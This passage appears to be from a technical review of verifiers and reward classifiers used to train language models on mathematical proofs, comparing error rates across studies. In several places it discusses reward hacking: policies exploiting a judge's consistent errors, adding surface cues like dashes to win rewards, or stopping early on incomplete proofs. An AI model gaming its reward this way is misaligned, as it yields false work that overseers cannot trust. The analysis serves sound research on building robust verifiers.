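In the earlier example of seven proofs scoring 0.97 and one scoring 0.98, the standard deviation is 0.003. A threshold of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, would remove that group. A group with scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 has a standard deviation of 0.22 and would stay. DAPO would keep both groups, because it removes only groups whose rewards are all equal.

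The filter also discards small real differences, perhaps often on hard problems, where taking the lowest score pushes most rewards towards zero. The heavy checking also noticeably slowed training. MiniMax accepts both drawbacks, arguing that in long training runs, suppressing false positives matters more than raising average accuracy, even if false negatives increase.

MiniMax reports that M3, with a further search at test time, scored 35 of 42 on IMO 2025 and 36 of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The newsletter Engineer's Codex gives 27 and 26 for single attempts, so the search added eight and ten points. Readers cannot tell from these scores which safeguards worked, because M3 combines three specialist models, trained to write, check and repair proofs, and MiniMax's description of the reward system includes no run with one of the system's layers removed.

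### Few false positives or a high J

In Rad and colleagues' model of random errors, the sign of *J* determines whether the policy improves, and a higher *J* generally makes it learn faster. A developer who accepted this model would instead choose the classifier with the highest *J*, without favouring either kind of error.

NVIDIA's data show how far the two aims can diverge. Moshkov and colleagues tested several acceptance rules on 300 proofs, counting a proof as correct if the jury gave it full marks. The table's last two columns follow from the error rates, with precision calculated for a policy whose proofs are correct 20% of the time.

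| Rule for accepting a proof | False positive rate | False negative rate | *J* | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model: 8 of 8 checks | 31.6% | 22.8% | 0.46 | 38% |
| Fine-tuned model: 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 0.26 | 63% |
| Fine-tuned and reinforcement-learning models: 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 0.44 | 40% |
| The same two models: 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 0.24 | 37% |
| The same two models: 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 0.18 | 81% |

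NVIDIA used the last rule to decide when to stop searching for a proof. A false acceptance would end the search with an invalid proof, while a false rejection would only prolong it. In training, it is less clear which error is worse. If the last rule set a binary reward, 68% of groups of eight would contain no accepted proof, and the policy would learn nothing from them. If errors were random, the policy would learn about twice as fast from the first rule, which has the highest *J*.

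But under the first rule, 62% of the rewards would go to false proofs, which becomes dangerous if the same kind of false proof keeps passing, as it did in the M2 run. MiniMax's aim is therefore safer for a long run if the judge makes consistent errors that the policy can exploit, while a high *J* matters more if the errors are random. The evidence from M2 and from planted errors suggests that, for proofs, the errors are more likely to be exploitable than random.

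A single *J* for a set of problems can also mislead. In Rad and colleagues' model, each problem has its own *J*, so a classifier with a good average could still make the policy worse on problems where *J* is negative. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* argues that averages are too coarse for checking a reward's quality.

A low false positive rate isn't enough either, since a classifier can reach zero by rejecting everything. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) proposes a third aim for the open-source proof verifier OSVerify, which should reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping its false negative rate below a small limit. None of the rules in the table would meet even a 20% limit.

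Requiring unanimity also does not remove mistakes that the checkpoints share. NVIDIA's strictest rule accepted 25 proofs, and the jury gave 23 of them full marks. One of the other two lost a point for a minor formality. The other scored zero because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample disproved its conclusion. All three NVIDIA checkpoints had given that proof full marks in all eight of their checks. If the same checkpoints were used to set a reward, taking their lowest score would not stop a policy from learning that argument.

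### Comparisons that change only the judge

None of these accounts of proof training compares two runs that differ only in the judge. Aggarwal and colleagues made such comparisons in 2026 with RLLM, a method in which a strong language model judges the policy's solutions. They used problems with final answers, so their tests did not rely on a model to grade proofs.

| Run | Was the final grader independent of the training judge? | Did people grade proofs? | Did a comparison isolate the judge? |
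|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Only in the tests graded by experts | Yes, on contests | No |
| Nemotron | Yes, but with shared blind spots | Yes, for the combined system at the IMO | No |
| QED-Nano | Partly: it wrote the marking schemes | One team member read a sample | No |
| MiniMax M3 | Grader not named in MiniMax's account | Not stated there | No |
| RLLM | Yes: reference answers | Not needed | Yes |

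In the main experiment, the policy was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the judge read each solution without a reference answer. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics contests.

| Judge used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2% |
| AceMath reward model | 36.1% |
| The policy's own starting model | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-32B without further training | 41.9% |
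| Qwen3-32B trained on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-32B trained on solutions by Qwen3-8B | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B trained on the policy's own solutions | 43.4% |

A stronger judge helped. Aggarwal and colleagues also conclude that a judge should be trained on the policy's own solutions, because the judges trained on other models' solutions became more accurate on their own validation data but did not produce a better policy.

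That second conclusion is less certain. The 1.5-point lead over the untrained judge comes almost entirely from one contest, HMMT 2024, where the scores were 33.3% and 26.7%. On the other four contests, the averages were 45.9% and 45.7%. The lead over the other two trained judges is about 1.3 points without HMMT, which is more robust but still small for single runs.

A second experiment produced a much larger effect. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on problems whose answers were equations, matrices and other objects that are hard to compare by rule. The runs differed only in the verifier, which was given a reference answer.

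| Verifier | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.3% | 12.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| General-verifier, 1.5 billion parameters | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.8% | 22.7% |

General-verifier agreed with human judgments on 83% of 168 difficult comparisons, against 95% for GPT-OSS-120B, yet the policy trained with it lost nearly all of its ability on the AIME. On an easier training set with mostly numerical answers, policies trained with the same three verifiers averaged between 28.7% and 30.5%. Verifier quality therefore mattered most where answers were hard to check. Proofs are even harder to check, but no comparable experiment has measured how much verifier quality matters for them.

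### Retraining the judge on newly discovered errors

The judge in RLLM trained on the policy's solutions only once, before the policy started to learn from it, so its training data included none of the tricks that the policy developed later. An obvious defence is to train the judge on those tricks as they appear. DeepSeek's alternation comes closest to this, but it had no control run. MiniMax trained its own classifier on verdicts collected during the M3 run, but outside judges set the rewards in that run.

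Repairing a known flaw has had a limited test in programming. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared training on a test suite that accepted some faulty programs with training on a stricter version. The stricter suite removed 8.37 points of inflation from the reward, which makes the reward a better measurement but doesn't show that the policy learned more. The other defence that uses newly discovered errors is correcting the policy with audits. It has worked in the digit-replacement task but hasn't been tested on proofs.

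A direct test would start two runs from the same prover and classifier. One run would keep the classifier fixed, and the other would regularly retrain it on proofs it had accepted but experts had found to be false. Experts who did not know which run a proof came from would then grade both provers' work on new problems. The retrained classifier would need to catch new kinds of error as well as those in its training data, because the policy could otherwise switch to errors the classifier still misses.

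## Tests on proofs from new problems and sources

A classifier that sets rewards has to judge proofs that the policy writes after the classifier's own training has ended. These proofs can be unfamiliar in several ways:

- The problem is new, but it comes from the same sources as the training problems.
- A different model wrote the proof, with its own style and its own mistakes.
- The problem comes from a harder contest.
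- The text follows the conventions of a research paper or a textbook.
- The graders apply another standard, for instance about how much detail a proof needs.

A classifier can be accurate on one kind of unfamiliar proof and inaccurate on another. For reinforcement learning, accuracy on proofs from a new source probably matters most, because the policy gradually develops a style and makes kinds of mistakes that no earlier model did.

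Yang and colleagues tested their classifier, Proof-RM, in several of these ways, as did Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues with LeanPRM. Both groups leave training a policy on the verdicts to future work, so their reported results concern only fixed sets of proofs.

| Classifier | Test | Material | What is new to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-RM | Its own test set | 238 proofs of 51 problems | The problems |
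| Proof-RM | Open Proof Corpus | 292 proofs of 65 contest problems | Problems, ways of producing the proofs, graders |
| Proof-RM | ProofBench | 435 proofs of 145 problems | Problems, graders, a stricter standard |
| Proof-RM | Restyled proofs | Its own test set, rewritten | The problems and the writing style |
| Proof-RM | Best-of-k | 864 proofs of 18 recent olympiad-level problems | Problems, some of the writers |
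| LeanPRM | LeanPRM-Bench | 200 proofs of 200 theorems | The theorems |
| LeanPRM | Hard2Verify | Proofs whose correctness is hard to establish | Problems, source of the proofs, labels |
| LeanPRM | ProcessBench | 3,400 short solutions | Problems, type of solution, labelling standard |
| LeanPRM | PRMBench | 6,216 solutions that probe particular weaknesses | Problems, type of solution, labels |
| LeanPRM | IMO-GradingBench | About 33 proofs for each of 30 olympiad-level problems | Problems, source of the proofs, human grades |

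### Accuracy on held-out and human-labelled proofs

The first test of Proof-RM changes only the problems. Human experts labelled each of the 238 proofs twice. Yang and colleagues kept the proofs on which the labelling models had disagreed, so this set includes hard cases that the training set lacks. The Open Proof Corpus is a more demanding test of generalisation because another research group collected the proofs by different methods. Human experts judged those proofs.

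| Model | Own test set | Open Proof Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, untrained | 71.6% | 70.8% |
| 8 billion parameters, trained | 76.8% | 75.7% |
| 14 billion parameters, untrained | 71.9% | 69.4% |
| 14 billion parameters, trained | 79.0% | 77.4% |
| 32 billion parameters, untrained | 72.5% | 70.2% |
| 32 billion parameters, trained | 82.4% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.5% | 82.7% |

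Training helped about as much on the Open Proof Corpus as on the classifier's own test set, so most of what it learned was not specific to its training data. Larger models also gained more, although all three were almost equally accurate before training.

A change in strictness alone cannot explain the results, because the two test sets have different shares of correct proofs. In the home test set, 59% of the proofs are correct, compared with 37% in the Open Proof Corpus. If the classifier had only become more lenient, with its false rejection rate falling by as much as its false acceptance rate rose, its accuracy would have improved on the home test set and dropped on the Open Proof Corpus. An equal shift toward strictness would have had the opposite effect.

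Comparisons with other companies' models are less clear. The largest classifier scored 7.9 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on Proof-RM's own test set but 1.4 points lower on the Open Proof Corpus, where OpenAI's o3 scored 83.1%. Proof-RM's test set favours its classifiers because it shares sources, writers and methods with their training data. The other models' scores on the Open Proof Corpus come from the paper that introduced it, so differences in prompting may also have contributed to the reversal.

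With 238 or 292 proofs, an accuracy near 80% has a 95% margin of error of about five points. The true margin is wider because each problem has four or five proofs, and a classifier may make the same error on all of them. Comparing the trained and untrained models is more precise because both classify the same proofs. At 8 billion parameters, the gain on the home set is about 12 proofs. If the two models disagreed on 48 proofs, for example, the trained one would be right on 30 and the untrained one on 18. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. At 32 billion parameters, the gain is about 24 proofs. With the same number of disagreements, the split would be 36 to 12, which would almost never occur by chance.

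Accuracy also doesn't determine a classifier's false positive rate, and a policy could learn very different things from two equally accurate classifiers whose false positive rates differ. At 81.3% accuracy, the largest classifier made about 55 mistakes on the Open Proof Corpus. Its false positive rate would be 30% if every mistake was accepting one of the 185 incorrect proofs, and zero if every mistake was rejecting one of the 107 correct ones.

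One example shows both progress and room for improvement. The problem is to prove that, for any positive integers *h* and *k* and any ε > 0, some positive integers *m* and *n* satisfy ε < |*h*√*m* − *k*√*n*| < 2ε. The faulty proof requires √*n* to be greater than *h*²/(2*k*ε) and less than (*h*² − *h*ε)/(2*k*ε). The second bound is smaller than the first, so no number satisfies both conditions. This contradiction is noted in the proof, which still continues with the claim that the expression takes every value in an interval, although *n* can only be a whole number.

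The untrained model accepted this proof and described its calculations as error-free. The trained classifier rejected it, pointing to the contradiction and questioning the claim about the interval. But many of its other objections were vague, such as a remark that the inequalities may contain flaws. The error was also unusually easy to spot because the proof itself used the word "contradiction".

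### A stricter standard and other writing styles

On ProofBench, Ma and colleagues' collection of expert-graded proofs, Yang and colleagues counted a proof as correct only if it had received 7 points out of 7. This standard was stricter than their own labelling instructions, which allowed minor omissions. A classifier that applied those instructions perfectly could therefore still be marked wrong for accepting a proof that had lost one point for a small gap. Some of the errors measured on ProofBench may reflect this difference in standards rather than a failure to assess the proof's reasoning.

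To vary the style, they had Gemini 3 Pro rewrite the proofs in their own test set to resemble research papers, textbooks and forum posts. They consider the results on these proofs and on ProofBench further evidence that the classifier generalises. The rewritten proofs can test whether an unfamiliar style misleads the classifier, but the mathematics still comes from contest problems. Real research papers rely on specialist definitions and on results from other papers, which this test leaves out. A rewrite could also make the original label wrong by repairing a gap or introducing an error.

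Yang and colleagues also ran an ablation to measure what each kind of variety in their training data contributes. They think the results support varying the sources, methods and writing models. Such variety would help explain why the gains carried over to the Open Proof Corpus, whose proofs came from yet another process.

### Labels from Lean compared with labels from people

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared two sources of training labels by training two copies of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They trained one on LeanPRM's Lean-derived labels and the other on PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human labels for the steps of short mathematical solutions. They used the same training method for both, with 500 updates of 64 proofs each, which came to about three passes through the LeanPRM data and less than half a pass through the much larger PRM800K.

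A third copy was trained to solve problems but not to judge solutions. The tests use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test and measure | Untrained | Trained to solve problems | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench: proofs with every step labelled correctly | 48.2% | 48.3% | 60.3% | 74.7% |
| Hard2Verify: balanced accuracy | 37.1% | 33.6% | 63.1% | 72.8% |
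| ProcessBench: F1 score | 74.3% | 71.2% | 83.0% | 74.9% |
| PRMBench: accuracy in locating the first error | 42.5% | 41.5% | 43.3% | 47.4% |
| IMO-GradingBench: balanced accuracy | 53.8% | 52.4% | 57.0% | 66.4% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with errors and the accuracy on correct ones.

LeanPRM outperformed PRM800K in four of the five comparisons. It led by 9.7 points on Hard2Verify and 9.4 points on IMO-GradingBench, the two tests most relevant to proof training because they contain long proofs of difficult problems from outside the LeanPRM data.

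The improvement over the untrained model on Hard2Verify probably overstates how much the classifier's judgement improved. The untrained model's balanced accuracy of 37.1% is worse than guessing, and a likely reason is that the scoring counts any answer in the wrong format as a mistake. Part of the rise to 72.8% may come from learning to label steps in the required format. The comparison with PRM800K is less affected, since both classifiers were trained on the same format for 500 updates.

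Each score is an average over three test runs, which mostly differed by less than two points. Those runs sampled answers from the same trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated. IMO-GradingBench has roughly 1,000 proofs, but they cover only 30 problems. The 9.4-point lead on this benchmark would be less certain if a few problems accounted for most of it.

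The experiment also cannot show that Lean's labels are better than human ones, because PRM800K consists of solutions to problems with short answers, while LeanPRM consists of proofs. The classifier trained on LeanPRM might have done better on proofs simply because it was trained on them. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge this and name the missing control, a classifier trained on the same proofs with labels from a language model. If that classifier did equally well, Lean would have helped mainly by organising a useful set of proofs.

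The ProcessBench results support this concern. The PRM800K classifier led by 8.1 points on this benchmark, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. The labelling standards also differ, because ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. A classifier that learned LeanPRM's stricter standard would mark errors in solutions that are labelled correct in ProcessBench.

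A longer LeanPRM run fits this explanation. It trained another 4-billion-parameter classifier for about three times as many updates on partly different data. The classifier's scores rose to 79.0% on Hard2Verify and 71.8% on IMO-GradingBench but fell to 72.6% on ProcessBench, slightly below the untrained model's score.

Increasing the classifier from 4 billion to 8 billion parameters brought little further benefit. After 500 updates, the larger model scored 75.0% on LeanPRM-Bench, about the same as the smaller one, and their scores on IMO-GradingBench were within a point of each other. Proof-RM improved steadily with size, but it used larger models and different tests.

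### Whether skill at proving carries over to judging

The copy of Qwen3-4B trained to solve problems improved its accuracy on new problems of the same kind from 30.0% to 47.5%. But it was no better than the untrained model at judging proofs, and it scored slightly lower on all four tests from outside LeanPRM. A developer therefore cannot assume that a policy will become a good classifier as it gets better at mathematics. The copy was trained on problems with final answers, so learning to write full proofs might help more.

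Models that specialise in writing proofs for Lean also judge them poorly. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, collected 250 pairs, each with a Lean proof that compiles and a faulty alternative. Claude Opus 4.5 helped create the faulty versions in five ways, with 50 pairs for each:

- changing a single detail of a correct proof
- adding comments that defend a wrong argument
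- answering in Python instead of Lean
- making mistakes that are common in automated provers
- writing a long, sophisticated proof that fails

Ulusan and colleagues asked existing models which proof in each pair was better. An answer counted only if the model chose the correct proof in both possible orders, so independent guesses would succeed 25% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.8%. The best open model trained to judge text, Selene-1-70B, scored 44.4%, and the best specialised prover, Gödel-V2-32B, scored 24.4%. They conclude that general judging ability transfers to formal proofs better than training in theorem proving does.

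The scores for individual kinds of error weaken this conclusion for the open judges. These judges were nearly perfect at noticing that an answer was in Python, which requires no understanding of the proof. The last column averages the scores for the other four kinds of error.

| Model | Type | Python | Other four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | General frontier model | 72% | 52% |
| Selene-1-70B | Open judge | 96% | 32% |
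| LMUnit-72B | Open judge | 94% | 23% |
| CompassJudger-14B | Open judge | 100% | 19% |
| RISE-Judge-7B | Open judge | 96% | 16% |
| Gödel-V2-32B | Specialised prover | 46% | 19% |

Without the Python pairs, Claude Opus 4.5 is still well ahead, but only Selene clearly beats the best prover. With 50 pairs of each kind, a score of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so many of the differences between the weaker models on a single kind of error could be due to chance.

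Some of the low scores reflect the order of the proofs more than the models' mathematical ability. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% of the time when it came second, so it mostly chose whichever proof came first. Training on labelled comparisons might correct this bias, which doesn't arise in a classifier that judges one proof at a time.

Ulusan and colleagues designed the test with partial credit in mind, because Lean gives no credit for an unfinished proof. But every pair in the test includes a correct proof, so a model could do well without being able to tell which of two failed attempts came closer to being correct.

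### Choosing among proofs of the same problem

GRPO compares each proof only with other proofs of the same problem, so a classifier can have high balanced accuracy over a whole test set and still be useless as a reward. Suppose 9 of 10 proofs of an easy problem are correct, but only 1 of 10 proofs of a hard one. A classifier that accepts every proof of the easy problem and rejects every proof of the hard one has a balanced accuracy of 90%. But it gives all proofs of the same problem the same reward, so the policy learns nothing.

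Best-of-N selection avoids this difficulty because the classifier chooses among proofs of a single problem. Yang and colleagues ran such a test, which they call best-of-k, on 18 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and other leading contests of late 2024 and 2025. Six language models wrote 48 proofs of each problem. Three of the models had also written training proofs for Proof-RM, while GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Qwen model had not. Two undergraduates judged every proof, and a third settled any disagreement. The judging took about 90 hours in total.

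The 8-billion-parameter classifier judged each proof eight times, and the proof with the highest average verdict was selected. Its choices were better than the baseline model's and equalled or beat those of some leading closed models, but the results appear only as curves. The test also had only eighteen problems, so a classifier that went from always picking a false proof to always picking a correct one on a single problem would raise its average by 5.6 points. Problems that every model or no model could prove were left out, so choosing well could make more difference here than in a typical training set.

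Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the 30 problems of IMO-GradingBench. Given *N* proofs of a problem, their method picks one at random from those the classifier accepts, or from all *N* if the classifier accepts none.

| Method of choosing from 16 proofs | Chosen proof is correct |
|---|---|
| At random | 32.4% |
| Classifier trained on PRM800K | 33.2% |
| Classifier trained on LeanPRM | 35.9% |

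The PRM800K classifier accepted about 79% of all proofs, although only 30% were correct, so its choices were almost random. LeanPRM beat random choice by 3.5 points, or about one more problem in 30.

This is a small benefit for a classifier with a balanced accuracy of 66.4%. One possible reason is that its scores partly reflect how easy each problem is, as in the invented example. Another is that many problems have almost no correct proofs or almost no incorrect ones, which leaves little to gain from choosing well. Reporting the balanced accuracy for each problem would help to distinguish these explanations. Either way, about two in three of the chosen proofs were wrong, and a binary reward would have reinforced such proofs.

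Averaging several verdicts per proof, as Yang and colleagues did, would let the same classifier rank the proofs it accepts.

### Frontier models as judges

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also ran the five tests on four commercial models released in 2026, with the same instructions but no further training. The table compares these models with the longer LeanPRM run, using the same measures as before.

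| Test | LeanPRM, longer run | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 78.7% | 71.7% | 80.3% | 78.3% | 75.3% |
| Hard2Verify | 79.0% | 83.1% | 81.0% | 86.0% | 85.5% |
| ProcessBench | 72.6% | 84.9% | 84.5% | 84.7% | 79.8% |
| PRMBench | 48.3% | 48.6% | 47.6% | 48.6% | 47.1% |
| IMO-GradingBench | 71.8% | 80.7% | 81.8% | 85.4% | 83.2% |

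On IMO-GradingBench, the commercial models had balanced accuracies of 80.7% to 85.4%, which is 8.9 to 13.6 points above the small classifier. A balanced accuracy of 85.4% corresponds to a *J* of 0.71, compared with 0.33 for the LeanPRM classifier after 500 updates. If each judge's two error rates were equal and 30% of a policy's proofs were correct, 29% of the rewards from Claude Fable 5.1, the best of the commercial models, would go to false proofs, compared with 54% of those from the small classifier. The small classifier needs far less computation per verdict, which matters when a run requires millions of verdicts.

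The small classifier comes close to the commercial models only on PRMBench, where every model scores below 50%, and on LeanPRM-Bench, where its training gave it an advantage. In one run of LeanPRM-Bench, all four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs. If the models made errors independently at the same rates, the expected number of such proofs would be less than one. The models may share weaknesses, or some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong or follow an unusual standard.

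At least one published example suggests a problem with the labels. Its theorem is that among any 1,985 distinct natural numbers with no prime factor above 25, four have a product that is a perfect fourth power. Only nine primes can be factors of these numbers. A number's parity vector records which of the nine appear an odd number of times, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible vectors. The fifth step of the proof is that any *n* such numbers contain at least (*n* − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching vectors. LeanPRM labels this step as the first error, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that the written argument doesn't justify the count.

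The argument in the fifth step seems sound, however. If *n* is greater than 512, two of the numbers must have the same vector. Removing them leaves *n* − 2 numbers, which contain at least (*n* − 514)/2 pairs by induction, and the removed pair brings the total to at least (*n* − 512)/2. The sixth step does contain a gap, because it counts the square roots of the pairs' products as if they were all different, but 2 × 72 and 8 × 18 are both 144. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at the sixth step, so the test marked their answers wrong. The LeanPRM classifier rejected the fifth step, which matched the label.

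In a second example, the commercial models were too lenient. A proof about quadratic functions defines a new symbol in its nineteenth step and then stops, without producing the two numbers that the theorem requires. All four commercial models accepted every step, while the LeanPRM classifier, following its training convention, marked the last step as incorrect. An incomplete proof can have only correct steps, so a judge that checks only individual steps could reward a policy for stopping early.

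The small classifier also missed errors that all four commercial models found. It mislabelled 12 of the 128 proofs that all four labelled correctly. One of these proofs, of an inequality, relied on an algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient. Expanding both sides would have exposed the mistake, but the classifier accepted the proof.

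## Tests of what the accuracy rests on, and whether it survives stronger proof writers

Shortcuts such as recognising a proof's source, which LeanPRM's developers had to guard against in training, can also inflate a classifier's test score. In the NVIDIA study *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) showed that this is possible on the Open Proof Corpus, where Proof-RM scored up to 81.3%. They used a small language model to turn each problem and proof into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a text. A two-layer neural network trained on the embeddings alone predicted the label correctly for 75.34% of the test proofs.

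They also tried a simple text-search rule. It labels a proof correct if the proof contains three dashes in a row and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle", and incorrect otherwise. This rule scored 65.07%.

| Judge | Accuracy on the 292 test proofs |
|---|---|
| Human labeller (estimate) | 90.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, majority of eight verdicts | 87.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% |
| Network that sees only embeddings | 75.3% |
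| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% |
| Rule based on "triangle" and dashes | 65.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% |

The network's score is much stronger evidence than the rule's. Of the 292 proofs, 185 are incorrect, so a judge that rejected every proof would score 63.4%. The rule judges five more proofs correctly than that, and the network 35 more.

### How topic and author predict the label

Both shortcuts work because of the problems and writers included in the corpus. Language models often get geometry proofs wrong, so the word "triangle" suggests that a proof is incorrect. OpenAI's reasoning models wrote more correct proofs than the other models and usually separate sections with dashes, so dashes indicate a stronger proof writer. An embedding can contain both clues and many subtler ones.

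Suppose two models each write half of the proofs in a test set, and one is right 70% of the time and the other 20%. A classifier that accepts every proof from the stronger model and rejects every proof from the weaker one is 75% accurate, even though it has only learned to tell the two models apart.

A classifier that relies on a proof's author or topic would be as useless a reward as one that only recognises easy problems, because all the proofs in a GRPO group share both. A cue like dashes is more dangerous because the policy can add them to any proof, and the first proofs to contain them would have the highest advantages in their group.

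The same imbalance can make training less effective. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an earlier study of judges for final answers, which found that training worked better when every model contributed both correct and incorrect solutions than when some models' solutions were all correct or all incorrect.

### The ceiling set by human labels

Human labellers on the corpus are an estimated 90.4% accurate. If the test labels are no more accurate than that, about 28 of the 292 are wrong, and a perfect classifier would score only about 90.4%. GPT-OSS-120B scores eight proofs below that.

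If the wrong labels are independent of a classifier's own mistakes, its measured accuracy is

0.904 × *t* + 0.096 × (1 − *t*),

where *t* is its true accuracy. The second term counts the proofs on which the classifier and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. A measured 87.7% then corresponds to a true accuracy of about 97%. But the independence assumption is doubtful, because a persuasive false proof can fool a person and a model alike. Such shared mistakes raise the measured score, so GPT-OSS-120B could be well below 97%. The corpus can show that one classifier is much worse than another, but it can't rank the best ones.

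Mahdavi and colleagues considered the labels too noisy for training GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a weaker model instead, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### What training on the corpus changed

The classifier wrote 16 checks of each training proof and earned a reward for each verdict that matched the label. Mahdavi and colleagues then tested it on two new sets. The first contains 204 proofs from three contests held in 2025, which are harder than the corpus and have more reliable labels. The second contains solutions to 19 difficult problems with whole-number answers. Half of the solutions to each problem reach the right answer, so knowing the topic gives no advantage.

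They also compared two prompts. The lenient one, written for the Open Proof Corpus, tells the classifier to accept any proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7. The strict one, from a system built for olympiad problems, tells it to accept only proofs that justify every step rigorously. Each figure in the table uses the majority of five verdicts and is an average over 32 repetitions.

| Classifier | Contest proofs: precision | Contest proofs: recall | Final answers: precision | Final answers: recall |
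|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, lenient prompt | 22.88% | 99.96% | 60.41% | 67.43% |
| Trained, lenient prompt | 54.03% | 94.57% | 62.59% | 17.18% |
| Untrained, strict prompt | 57.58% | 87.06% | 64.85% | 15.53% |
| Trained, strict prompt | 49.66% | 95.81% | 66.29% | 22.65% |

With the lenient prompt, training more than doubled precision on the contest proofs. For every 100 correct proofs in that set, the untrained classifier accepted about 337 false ones and the trained classifier about 80. That would be a large improvement in a reward model. But with the strict prompt, the untrained classifier accepted about 64, although it also rejected more correct proofs.

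Precision on the final-answer problems rose only from 60.41% to 62.59%, a change smaller than the 3.59-point standard deviation of the trained classifier's results. That standard deviation understates the uncertainty because it measures only the variation between repeated judgments of solutions to the same 19 problems.

### Whether the classifier only became stricter

Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that training mainly recalibrated the classifier. They suspect that it learned to recognise the style of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, but hardly improved at judging the mathematics. The error rates on the final-answer problems, calculated from the published precision and recall, are consistent with this.

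| Classifier | Right-answer solutions accepted | Wrong-answer solutions accepted | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained, lenient prompt | 67% | 44% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained, lenient prompt | 17% | 10% | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained, strict prompt | 16% | 8% | 0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained, lenient prompt | 50% | 8% | 0.42 |

Training and the stricter prompt had almost the same effect on the Qwen classifier. Each made it accept far fewer wrong solutions but also far fewer right ones, and each lowered *J*.

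A right answer can come from an invalid proof, however, so the drop in recall from 67% to 17% might be partly an improvement. But 37% of the solutions that the trained classifier accepted had wrong answers, and a solution with a wrong answer cannot be a valid proof. A perfect proof classifier would have a precision of 100% on this set, even if it accepted very few solutions.

Unchanged precision still doesn't prove that the classifier learned nothing about validity. The following invented figures match the measured ones closely.

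| Type of solution | Number | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, valid proof | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Right answer, invalid proof | 90 | 57 | 9 |
| Wrong answer | 100 | 44 | 10 |

Precision on final answers rises from 60% to 63%, as in the experiment, but the classifier's *J* for recognising valid proofs rises from 0.47 to 0.70.

This defence works only if very few of the right-answer solutions are valid proofs, and the results for GPT-OSS-120B suggest otherwise. With the same lenient prompt, it accepted half of the right-answer solutions and fewer of the wrong-answer ones than the trained classifier did. If its verdicts are roughly correct, many of the right-answer solutions are valid proofs and the trained classifier rejects most of those. However, GPT-OSS-120B wrote some of these solutions and might accept a solution simply because the solution's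 answer matches its own. Expert grades for the right-answer solutions would show how many are valid proofs.

Results on a third set are more favourable to training. On 429 proofs from ProofBench, the trained classifier had a precision of 73.7% and accepted 66% of the correct proofs. With a variant of the strict prompt, the untrained classifier had the same precision but accepted only 58%. Training therefore gave a benefit that this stricter prompt did not. It is unclear whether the classifier learned mathematics or more reliable surface cues, because neither set of proofs is balanced by author. Gemini wrote most of the correct proofs in the contest set, so a classifier that favoured Gemini's style would do well there.

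### What marking schemes add

Mahdavi and colleagues report that giving the classifier a grading rubric helped little on proofs, but their results depend on the test set.

| Classifier, lenient prompt | Contest proofs: F1 | ProofBench: F1 | Final answers: precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no rubric | 37.2% | 54.8% | 60.4% |
| Untrained, with rubric | 39.3% | 70.8% | 92.3% |
| Trained and tested without rubric | 68.8% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
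| Trained and tested with rubric | 56.7% | 76.5% | 98.2% |
| Trained without, tested with rubric | 73.4% | 70.2% | 99.3% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On the contest proofs, a rubric raised the untrained classifier's F1 by only two points, and training with rubrics worked less well than training without them. On ProofBench, however, a rubric raised the untrained classifier's F1 by 16 points, probably because the ProofBench rubrics come with the dataset and describe the standard the experts used for grading. This gain agrees with the earlier finding that o3 graded more accurately when it had a reference solution and a marking scheme.

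The high precision on final answers is little evidence of mathematical judgment, because the rubric for those problems is the expected answer and the classifier only has to compare two numbers.

Mahdavi and colleagues also revisited the dispute over binary and graded verdicts. When they averaged 32 judgments per proof, a seven-point scale was not consistently better than a binary one at selecting correct proofs. The seven-point scale was better at finding the best of several incorrect proofs, which raises the average grade of the selected proofs. However, ProofBench has only 29 selection problems, so each one accounts for 3.4 percentage points of accuracy.

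### Errors by stronger writers

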